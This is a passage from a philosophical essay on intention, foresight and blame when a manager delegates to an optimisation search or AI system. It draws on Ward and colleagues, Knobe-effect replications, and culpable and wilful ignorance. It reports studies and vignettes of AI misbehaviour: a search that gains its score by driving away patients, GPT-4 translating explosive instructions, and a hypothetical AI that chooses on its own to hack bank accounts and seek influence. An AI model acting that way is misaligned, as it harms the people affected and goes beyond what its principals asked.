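We can test which results of plan B the clinic's search intended by guaranteeing them one at a time under plan A. Plan B's average is 18 minutes.

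| Guaranteed under plan A | Plan A's average | At least as good as plan B? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4 minutes | No |
| The 20 complex cases leave | 16 minutes | Yes |
| Complaints rise | 22.4 minutes | No |
| Both | 16 minutes | Yes, but the complaints are unnecessary |

If the complex cases left under plan A, only the 80 routine patients would remain. They wait 16 minutes each, and might wait less because staff would have fewer people to see. Plan B would then have scored no better than plan A, so the search intended the complex cases to leave. Guaranteeing more complaints would not have improved plan A's score, so the search did not intend the complaints.

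In their informal definition, Ward and colleagues say that the guarantee must make the alternative "just as good". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude the departure, because an average of 16 minutes is better than 18. But their formal definition uses ≤, so the alternative need only be at least as good. Even the strict reading would include the departure if we compared plan B with the clinic's existing arrangements, because the average would fall from 28 minutes to exactly 18 if the complex cases left and nothing else changed.

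The calculation needs a suitable list of alternatives. Suppose the only other plan on the list drove the complex cases away with an endless telephone menu and averaged 19 minutes. Guaranteeing that these cases leave would not improve that plan, since they leave anyway, so the search would seem not to have intended their departure. This is like the man whose alternative job paid the same. A search that generates only a few candidates may have a list of this kind, so the result may depend on whether we compare plan B with the plans the search considered or with all those it could have found.

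The calculation also requires a known utility, which the search has because someone wrote its scoring formula. People rarely have anything so definite. Ashton also objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require utilities even for combinations that make little sense, such as an insurance payment for an explosion that never happened.

### The manager's choice of objective

The manager in the original story instead decided whether to give the search this objective. In the manager's subjective model, the objective affects the average wait, which affects how good the service is. The departure is not a variable in that model, so it can't belong to any set of outcomes that gave the manager a reason to act. The manager therefore did not intend the departure, although it is intended relative to the model that the search used to score plans.

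The manager's intentions should be judged by the manager's own model of the clinic, even if that model is inaccurate. Suppose, for simplicity, that the manager cares only about the average, which the search brings down to 18 minutes. An accurate model would wrongly suggest that the manager intended the complex cases to leave, because if they had been going to leave anyway, the average would have been 18 minutes without the search. Ward and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a man who is on his way to kill his uncle. He is so nervous that he loses control of his car and hits a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the man's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill the pedestrian.

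A court took a similar view of trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading program made trades at about 250 times the going rate. It was using a fallback price that its programmer had set nine months earlier for times without market data. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program. The argument failed because nobody had established that the programmer knew traders would accept such a price only by mistake. The court relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, so the case may be a poor guide to systems that learn their own behaviour.

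At the clinic, the answer can change if the manager saw the risk. Suppose a manager expects the search to return plan A with 90% probability and plan B with 10%, and would otherwise leave the average at 28 minutes. If this manager cares only about the average, we can apply the definition of Ward and colleagues as follows:

- Running the search gives an expected average of 0.9 × 22.4 + 0.1 × 18 = 21.96 minutes.
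- Getting plan A's result in the 90% of cases without running the search, and no departure in the other 10%, gives 0.9 × 22.4 + 0.1 × 28 = 22.96 minutes.

The second figure is worse, so the chance of a departure is part of what makes the search worth running. This manager intends the departure if it occurs, although it was unlikely. Suppose instead that the manager considers losing the 20 patients as bad as adding 30 minutes to the average. Running the search is then equivalent to an average of 0.9 × 22.4 + 0.1 × 48, or 24.96 minutes. That is better than 28 but worse than plan A's result alone, at 22.96. The departure drops out of the set, and this manager only risks it. Two managers can therefore give the same instruction, with the same beliefs about what might happen, but intend different things.

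Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blame separate from intention. They define how blameworthy an action *a* is for an outcome, compared with an alternative *a*′, as:

δ × (N − extra cost of *a*′) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is under *a* than under *a*′. N is a number larger than any cost, and it sets how far cost counts as an excuse. An action's overall blameworthiness is its highest score against any alternative. Suppose scoring only the average creates a 10% risk of driving patients away, while a more careful objective creates none but costs 1 unit of effort. If N is 10, the manager's blameworthiness for the departure is 0.1 × 9/10, or 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to use the probabilities a person should have assigned. A manager who never thought of the risk can therefore be blameworthy for a departure they did not intend.

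### Tests on learned agents

We can read the clinic's scoring formula, but we usually can't read the beliefs and utilities of a system that learned its behaviour from data. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based only on behaviour. Let Γ(M) be the policy that an agent adopts in environment M. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed in circumstances W)

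As before, Y and W must contain nothing unnecessary. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent adopts the best policy after any change to its environment, and leaves an alternative only for a strictly better policy. At the clinic, we could run the search on simulated patients and make the 20 complex cases leave under every plan. The search would switch to plan A, so it behaviourally intended their departure. If we instead made complaints rise under every plan, the search would stay with plan B.

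Ward and colleagues applied this test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. The designers wanted their agents to learn to do this. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change course for it, so that agent intended to get the coin.

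They also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, by changing the prompt and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it intended the user to get help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, and so intended the means as well as the end.

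In one result that was harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised them all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, so a change in behaviour is not always evidence of an intention.

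These demonstrations used individual exchanges, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way. The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat behaviourally intends a warm room, because it turns off the heating if someone warms the room by other means. Ward and colleagues say that attributing intentions becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. This leaves open whether such a system has real aims.

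### Power over an outcome

Another method measures how far an agent's behaviour favours an outcome, compared with everything it could have done. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an agent's scope of agency as the gap between the best and worst policies for reaching the outcome. The intention quotient measures where the agent's own policy falls in that gap:

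(agent's chance − lowest chance) / (highest chance − lowest chance)

Suppose a self-driving car's possible policies gave it between a 10% and a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian. If its actual policy gave a 20% chance, the scope of agency would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient would be (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.125, which is little evidence that it was trying to hit anyone. On ice, the chance might be between 48% and 52% whatever the car did. The scope would then be only 0.04, so even a high quotient would be weak evidence. Over a whole journey, the method gives more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

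Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses these measures to investigate harm after it has happened. If the incident provides too little evidence, the method generates similar scenarios and examines what the agent would have done in them. Cano Córdoba suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if they cause it negligently or accidentally.

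A high quotient does not by itself distinguish a means from a side effect. If no other plan would have caused either result, plan B is as effective as possible at driving the complex cases away and at provoking complaints, so both results have a quotient of 1. To separate them, we would need a scenario in which the plan with the lowest average drove patients away without provoking complaints. The search would choose that plan, and the quotient for complaints would fall to 0.

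### Scoring whole systems

Some researchers measure how strongly a system pursues goals in general. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability by using smaller tasks to estimate what a model can do, then testing whether it uses those abilities on a larger task. A model that could take many measurements to improve an estimate, but stops after a few, is less goal-directed than one that keeps going. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for looking inside the model as well, and combines tests in altered environments with an analysis of internal representations. This analysis could help in cases like the C-4 translation, where two explanations fit the behaviour.

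*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test to help decide how much oversight a system needs. Evaluators would score the system's purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time and coherence, each from 0 to 4, and the average would place it on one of five levels. In a hypothetical example, an AI system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it on the second-highest level, so a lawyer would have to approve important clauses. Developers could lower a system's score by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

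Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal and warn that systems might behave differently under evaluation. The equal weighting also hides differences that matter for intention. A system that scored 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight would average 3.0 as well, although it anticipated none of the consequences of its actions. A clinic manager could use such a score to decide how closely to check a system's plans, but would still have to examine plan B to learn that it worked by driving patients away.

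## How people attribute intention and blame

The formal definitions do not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. If plan B had brought the clinic compliments instead of complaints, the search would not have intended those either. Ordinary judgements of intention do seem to depend on this. In most experiments since 2003, people have tended to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it was harmful, but not when it was beneficial. Psychologists call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect after the philosopher who reported it. It matters for delegated searches because patients, colleagues and jurors will judge a principal by the ordinary concept of intention, not by a causal model.

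### The chairman

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories at random. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits. In one story, the vice-president adds that it will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other story is almost identical, except that the programme helps the environment.

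Most people who read about the harm (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said that he helped it intentionally. Yet the chairman wants the same thing in both stories, and is equally well informed and equally indifferent to the environment.

Knobe then checked that the result also held beyond companies and pollution. He told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said the lieutenant had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, people rated the blame deserved at an average of 4.8 out of 6 but the praise deserved at only 1.4, and those who gave higher ratings of either were more likely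 to call the side effect intentional.

Knobe was addressing a dispute among philosophers over whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Mele had argued that they don't, whereas Bratman thought they sometimes do, as when a runner knowingly wears out heirloom sneakers. Mele gave up his view in response to an early version of Knobe's paper. Knobe was more cautious, and allowed that people might be wrong when they call side effects intentional. Still, his results suggest that most people would probably say a manager who read and approved plan B provoked the complaints intentionally, although the complaints did nothing to lower the average.

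### Replications and their limits

The effect has held up in much larger experiments. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings with participants from many countries, and 13 of them disappeared or reversed. The chairman result was slightly stronger than in the original study. On a seven-point scale of how intentional the side effect was, 7,982 people rated the harm 5.34 on average and the help 2.17.

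Most experiments on the Knobe effect have used convenience samples, such as students or visitors to a park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, surveyed a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional, a wider gap than in nearly all the earlier studies. The gap was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people with no migration background, and about 11 points wider among people in managerial jobs. The researchers had not predicted these differences, which therefore need confirming.

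The effect reverses in some places. *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) replaced the chairman with a chief executive or a village high chief, depending on local custom. The usual pattern was clear in the United States, South Korea and one of two groups in Mexico, and weaker in Honduras, Costa Rica and the other Mexican group. In Samoa, people were more likely to call the help intentional than the harm, and Vanuatu showed a weaker reversal. Follow-up experiments suggested that the wording did not cause the reversal but that the chief's high status might have. The Costa Rican story also involved a chief, and the answers there leaned the usual way, but only 21 people took part.

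Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 stories to 416 Iranian students, with 26 reading each, and found the asymmetry in none of them. A gap as wide as Knobe's would normally show up even in groups of 26. But this experiment changed the stories as well as the country, so it is hard to tell which change explains the result. The effect is well established in several countries, including the United States and Germany, but nobody has shown that it is universal.

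### Rival explanations

*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations it covers into those that refer to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. The most discussed explanation of the first kind is that moral judgement is part of the concept. On this view, people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly, and philosophers who expected a purely psychological concept were mistaken.

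The breadth of the effect supports this explanation. Robbins and colleagues list studies that found it in children as young as four, and others that found it with different words, including "intention", "desire", "deciding" and "knowledge". In both stories, the vice-president tells the chairman equally plainly what will happen to the environment, so if people are readier to say that the chairman knew about the harm than about the help, moral judgement seems to affect how they describe minds in general.

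Alternatively, people may have a morally neutral concept of intention and misapply it because they want to blame the chairman. In the German survey, people who said he had harmed the environment intentionally did blame him more, giving an average rating of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.7 among those who said he had not. But this does not show which judgement comes first. The effect also appears in people with brain damage that impairs their emotional responses, so it does not seem to depend on sudden anger. And the German managers were more likely than other people to call the harm intentional, but they blamed the chairman no more than others did. If a wish to blame him explained their answers, they should have blamed him more.

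A bias of this kind might be useful. In *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, Oda considers whether people tend towards the less harmful mistake. Overlooking someone who does harm on purpose can be dangerous, but it usually matters little whether a helpful person meant to help. This could explain why people have the bias, but it would not show whether the bias is part of the concept of intentional action or distorts how people apply it.

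Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, explains the asymmetry through norms. A person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person follows a norm intentionally only if guided by it. A driver who knowingly exceeds the speed limit is speeding intentionally, but one who stays below it only because of a traffic jam is not intentionally obeying it. Similarly, the chairman knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment, but no norm guides him when he helps it. This explains people's answers without treating them as mistakes or requiring "intentionally" to have a moral meaning of its own.

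*The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) argues instead that people see the environmental harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they think of such costs as incurred intentionally. In Machery's example, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop, learns that it now costs a dollar more, and buys it anyway. People readily say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but they are less ready to say that he intentionally obtained a commemorative cup if the drink happens to come in one. Paying a dollar is not immoral, so moral judgement cannot explain this difference. However, the man has to pay the extra dollar to get the drink, so the payment looks like a means and the cup like a side effect, and the example may show only that people distinguish the two.

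Waleszczynski, Obidzinski and Rejewska argue that judgements of intention depend on how good or bad the side effect and the main effect are relative to each other, and on whether the side effect influences the main one. The chairman's profits do not depend on what happens to the environment, whereas the average wait at the clinic falls because the complex cases leave. If this explanation is right, results from the chairman's story may not apply to a plan in which the harm helps produce the main effect.

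### Whether the effect is an artefact

All of these explanations take people's answers more or less at face value. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suspected that the answers were misleading. They accepted, as Knobe notes in a reply, that moral considerations influence how people use the word "intentionally". But saying "he didn't do it intentionally" usually seems to offer an excuse, so people may say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally only because they don't want to appear to excuse him.

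If people call the harm intentional only to condemn the chairman, they should stop once they can condemn him in another way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported in 2021 that they did. Participants rated how far they agreed that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. They agreed about as much as other participants agreed that he had not intentionally helped it.

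Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, point out that people may have agreed with this long sentence because they agreed with its second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of whether the harm was intentional and whether the chairman was blameworthy. Participants could therefore blame him without calling the harm intentional. Even so, 52% ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, and only 21% ranked "not intentional but blameworthy" first.

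In a further experiment with 250 people, Sytsma and colleagues showed some participants all four statements and others only one. If people had called the harm intentional merely to express disapproval, they should have agreed less with "intentional and blameworthy" when they could see the alternatives. The ratings hardly changed. The samples were small and recruited through advertisements for a free personality test, but the results make it unlikely that the effect is due only to politeness or emphasis.

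Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from the differences between groups that there is almost certainly no single true explanation. That conclusion may be premature, because if Holton is right, one mechanism would produce different answers among people who accept different norms about companies, chiefs or the environment.

### A threat to double effect

The doctrine of double effect uses intention to help decide whether an act is wrong, so we need to identify the intention first. If people call a harm intentional partly because they disapprove of it, they are doing what Delaney called backsolving. Two people who disagree about whether a bombing was justified might then also disagree about whether the pilot killed the children intentionally, and neither could use the doctrine to persuade the other.

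A defender of the doctrine can reply that it concerns what a person intends, whereas Knobe asked what the chairman did intentionally. Bratman had already separated these questions, and argued that we use the word "intentionally" partly to hold people responsible. Under Duff's test of failure, the chairman intended neither the harm in one of Knobe's stories nor the help in the other, because the programme would have been just as successful if the environment had not changed.

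This reply is weaker than it seems, because researchers have also found the asymmetry when they ask about the chairman's "intention". People do not seem to distinguish the two questions. But the test of failure depends on what the chairman was trying to achieve, not on how people use either word. Someone who strongly disapproves of pollution can still work out that he was trying to make money. The experiments are therefore a better reason to distrust quick impressions of what someone intended than to abandon the distinction between intending and foreseeing. They matter most where a jury or an ethics committee relies on such impressions.

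People also appear to distinguish means from side effects when the harm is the same. In two scenarios from Klein and colleagues, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a looping side track, where it kills one man. In one, a heavy object stops the trolley and the man is standing in front of it, while in the other the man's body stops it. Of 7,923 people, 64% thought the diversion permissible when the death was a side effect, and 53% when it was a means. The man dies in both scenarios, so the badness of his death cannot explain the difference. However, the difference is modest and a majority accepted the killing even as a means, so few people seem to hold the strict version of the doctrine.

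### What the chairman knew

In Knobe's story, the vice-president warns the chairman about the environment before the chairman decides, whereas nobody warned the manager in the original clinic story. Knobe's finding therefore applies to the complaints that the informed manager expected, but we can't infer from it alone what people would say about a plan that nobody foresaw.

The rival explanations suggest different answers. If Holton is right, the effect should disappear, because the original manager did not knowingly break any norm. If a wish to blame distorts people's judgements, the effect might persist, since people could be angry enough at a careless manager to say the manager intentionally turned sick patients away. If moral judgement is part of the concept of intentional action, the answer depends on whether the concept also requires foresight. Everyday speech suggests that it does,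 since we do not say that a driver intentionally hit an unseen child, however terrible the result.

Another experiment in the same project gives some indirect support. Klein and colleagues told about 4,000 people that a man had knocked over a tray of glasses, which seriously harmed a baby. On scales from 1 to 7, people gave the man an average of 5.4 for responsibility but only 3.6 for how intentional the act was, so on average they held him responsible without regarding the act as clearly intentional. The experiment was about something else and did not vary what the man foresaw.

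### When an AI system chooses the means

Early experiments on machines mainly tested whether people would blame them at all. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about a human, an organisation or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked serious harm. People blamed all three to a similar extent and attributed similar states of mind to them. They could have said that the robot "knew" the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but they did not. The study predates current AI agents, and its story did not include a user who had set the robot's goal.

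The main story in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) is much closer to a delegated search. Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers various options, decides by itself that hacking into bank accounts is the best one, and takes millions of dollars. The story makes clear that Brown did not ask it to commit a crime.

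In the first of five studies, 50 people from Britain and the United States rated Brown and the system separately on scales from 0 to 100. The system scored higher than Brown for causing the harm (80.4 against 42.2), for blame (78.4 against 45) and for how far it could have foreseen the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). About a quarter of the participants' explanations for their ratings mentioned intent or foreseeability, and a fifth mentioned the system's autonomy.

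The second study varied how much Brown decided. When he told the system to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, the order reversed, with Brown scoring 82 for causing the harm and the system 62.2. In another version, Brown only told the system about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign. The system chose the goal itself, concluding that money would increase its own influence. The third study swapped the roles, so an AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings.

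| Who chose what | Brown: cause | AI: cause | Brown: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means; the AI hacked | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown chose the goal; the AI chose the means and hacked | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means and hacked | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means; Brown hacked | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI chose the goal; Brown chose the means and hacked | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

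People's ratings of Brown depended heavily on whether he chose the means, but hardly at all on whether he chose the goal. They blamed him about as much when he asked the system for money as when he mentioned his ambitions and the system then set its own goal. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of ten points or so. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that people treat the choice of an objective as the decisive act.

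The role swap shows that people also judge humans and machines differently in the same position. Brown scored 50 for blame when he asked the system for money and it chose to hack, whereas the system scored 26 when it asked Brown and he chose to hack. Perhaps people hold humans to a higher standard. Or perhaps they think a human who receives a vague request is freer to refuse a criminal way of meeting it, which leaves less blame for whoever made the request. None of the five studies tested a request from one person to another, which would help separate these explanations.

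The fourth study added the system's developer. In the version where the system chose the means, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while it worked. The developer scored about 82 for causing the harm, the system 73 and Brown 38. Brown's rating was lower than in the second study, although he had now also left the system unsupervised. The system's rating hardly changed. In the version where Brown had ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests, Brown scored about 86 and the developer about 78.

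Changing how the story described the system had an even larger effect. In the fifth study, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. Brown made the same request as before, but his rating for causing the harm fell from 51 to 25, and his rating for blame fell from 50 to 28. Splitting the search into two parts does not seem like a good reason to halve a principal's responsibility. Ratings like these are useful for predicting how the public will react to an accident, but they are a poor guide to how much responsibility a principal bears.

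Carro and Lagnado measured causality, blame, foreseeability and how likely the harm would have been without each party. They did not ask whether Brown intended the harm or brought it about intentionally. We can't infer either from the blame he received, because people also blame others for carelessness. In the German survey, even those who denied that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally blamed him a good deal.

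There appears to be no study yet of how people answer the chairman's question about someone who delegates to an AI system. The nearest is *You Did That on Purpose!*, which concerns side effects caused by robots themselves. It found the usual asymmetry for a human and for a robot that closely resembled one, but not for a less humanlike robot. To learn how people judge principals, researchers could describe a manager whose search finds either a harmful or a helpful plan, and vary whether the manager expected it. They would need to ask separately whether the manager intended the result, brought it about intentionally, and deserves blame. They would also need to vary whether the result was a means or a side effect, which Knobe's stories do not do.

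## Unforeseen outcomes that should have been expected

People can be to blame for a harm that never crossed their minds. A parent who leaves a toddler beside a swimming pool to answer the phone doesn't intend the child to fall in, and may not think of the danger, but can still be to blame if it happens. Similarly, even if the manager in the original story never intended the complex cases to leave, we can ask whether the manager should have expected it.

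### When ignorance is no excuse

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an action only if the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it and its consequences. The manager had no idea that the new form would drive anyone away, and so seems to fail the second condition. But as Rudy points out in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it.

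To show that someone is to blame for their ignorance, we usually look for an earlier fault. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control of the car or awareness of the road at that moment, but we still blame the driver for hitting the child because of the earlier decision to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the resulting responsibility as derivative. At the clinic, we would trace the harm to when the manager chose the objective, or decided to carry out the winning plan without reading it.

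Tracing is less helpful if the person could not have seen the harm coming at the earlier time either. Manuel Vargas argued that this is true of many cases that seem suited to tracing. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that the problem is much smaller once we look more closely at what people must know to be responsible.

Whether someone should have expected the outcome of a delegated search depends largely on how specifically we describe that outcome. The manager could hardly have predicted a form that demanded a record of every earlier referral, but it was much easier to predict that some plan might lower the average by getting rid of the patients who wait longest. The second description seems specific enough, since it includes what is wrong with plan B. Similarly, drunk drivers can be to blame for hitting a child without having foreseen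 which child they would hit.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a failure to find out blameworthy. Suppose three managers each start the search and adopt its plan without reading it. Asha knows she ought to read it but goes to lunch instead. Boris never thinks of reading it, because he doesn't care what happens to difficult patients. Clara cares about them and knows searches exploit averages, but she has a busy day and forgets to read the plan.

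*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, so they would blame only Asha. Attributionists blame people whose ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern, so they would also blame Boris. Neither view seems to make Clara culpable. Rudy rejects the volitionist view because it defines control too narrowly, and proposes defining control by people's capacities instead. On such a view, Clara may be culpable because she was able to remember the danger and had every opportunity to do so.

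Volitionism has the awkward consequence that the principals who think least about their objectives would be the hardest to blame. A standard based on capacities avoids this, but it must account for what each person could reasonably do. An analyst who has worked with optimisation software for years should notice that an average leaves out people who never arrive. It would be unfair to expect the same of a receptionist who typed in the objective on their first day.

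### Porter on harms that nobody foresaw

Some harms would surprise even a careful principal. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a hypothetical, well-run care home where robots help residents stand up. The developers worked with physical therapists to make the robots safe. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches Tom's shoulders and wrists.

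Cases like this seem to leave the "responsibility gap" that Popa denies. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a further difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence a system that it is hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. It also reports a consensus that the systems themselves lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires.

Porter's solution is to ask separately whether a harm is attributable to someone, meaning that it is fair to judge them morally for it, and whether they deserve blame.

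Porter proposes a special form of tracing for attributability. When people delegate to an autonomous system, its effects are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, because they start the task, authorise the system to do it, and have it take a human decision-maker's place. Starting the task would not be enough by itself, since a person who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Porter also counts developers and regulators as principals, because they prepare and approve the system for its role, so the clinic's manager would share responsibility with them.

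Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to accept its role, which a machine probably can't do. Porter requires only that the machine take over a task that would need judgement from a human, and that its instructions leave open how to perform it. Unlike a washing machine, whose makers and user settle in advance what it will do, the clinic's search qualifies as a proxy under Porter's account because the manager specified only the score.

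Treating the manager as if they had acted personally doesn't mean that they intended the patients to leave. If the manager had designed the long form without an AI system and had not realised that it would put people off, they would have driven the patients away unintentionally.

Porter's standard for blame is strict. To avoid blame for an unforeseen harm, a principal must have met three conditions:

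- They took reasonable care.
- They considered the fairness of the risk as well as its size, including who would bear it and whether those people could resist it.
- They delegated for a purpose good enough to justify the risk.

In another of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when it injures a child it failed to detect in the dappled light under some trees. She is not obviously careless. But Porter holds that a morally neutral purpose is not enough to justify the risk, so she may still be to blame.

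This seems too strict. Careful people drive themselves to the supermarket every day, and we don't usually blame them for accidents they could not have prevented. If the car drives better than Jacinta does, she made the child safer by using it. Porter argues that being hurt by a machine is a different kind of harm, partly because a person may have had no real chance to intervene. That is a good reason to hold manufacturers to a high standard, but a weaker reason to blame a careful passenger. Many other passengers take the same risk and hurt nobody. Porter responds, borrowing from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, that the unlucky ones are blameworthy for more things than the others, but not more blameworthy.

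We can criticise the clinic's manager without such a strict standard. A shorter wait is a good purpose, but the manager did not consider who would bear the risk of a badly chosen average. That risk fell mainly on the patients with complex conditions, who had no say. If the manager had asked which patients the search could leave worse off, they would probably have thought of those with the longest waits, and might then have noticed the flaw in the score.

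### Choosing not to know

Unlike the original manager, who never suspected anything, some principals suspect that a search will cause harm and decide not to find out. *Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch 2019) gives the example of a car company's chief executive who suspects, correctly, that middle managers are faking emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate, but the chief executive says the money should go on the new headquarters and orders them never to mention the subject again.

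Sarch calls this wilful ignorance and defines it as seriously suspecting that something is true and deliberately failing to take reasonably available steps to find out. Someone who meant to investigate but forgot may be negligent, but is not wilfully ignorant. Clara doesn't fit the definition because her mind was on other things. Asha fits it only if she seriously suspected that the plan was harmful and chose not to check.

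The US Supreme Court set out a similar test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case (opinion on FindLaw). SEB had invented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its fryer in the United States, but did not tell the lawyer that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent.

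The relevant law required knowledge that the sales infringed a patent. The lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court required more, holding that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The Court decided that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge, and that Pentalpha's conduct met even this stricter test.

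Simons (2022) objects that the opinion passes over real differences between courts. One federal appeals court, for example, does not require proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth, and neither does the Model Penal Code. These differences matter when a principal leaves a plan unread. Under Sarch's definition, deliberately not reading it can be enough, but the Supreme Court's wording suggests that the principal must do something to stay ignorant, such as telling staff to remove the patient forecast from the summary.

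Wilful blindness also depends on how strongly a person suspects the truth. The director of 1,000 clinics thought there was a 10% chance that the system was prone to exploiting the average, and could have had it tested. *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability, and 10% is not high, so a director who refuses the test is probably not wilfully blind under that standard. Sarch allows the threshold to vary with the harm at stake and thinks a suspicion of 30% or 40% can be enough. If the system might turn away thousands of sick people, a 10% suspicion may be enough to make refusing a cheap test very reckless, whether or not it counts as wilful blindness.

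### As bad as knowing

Courts usually justify this doctrine by saying that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. Sarch makes the claim precise by comparing two people who commit the same act in the same circumstances, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. The claim is that the wilfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows.

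Sarch (2014) argues in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only in some cases, and bases this narrower claim on a duty to investigate. According to *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a discussion of Sarch's theory, someone violates this duty when they foresee a risk in what they plan to do, know that they can look into it without undue harm, and decide not to. A manager who could investigate only by reading patients' confidential records might have a good reason to remain ignorant, and would then be less culpable than someone who knew.

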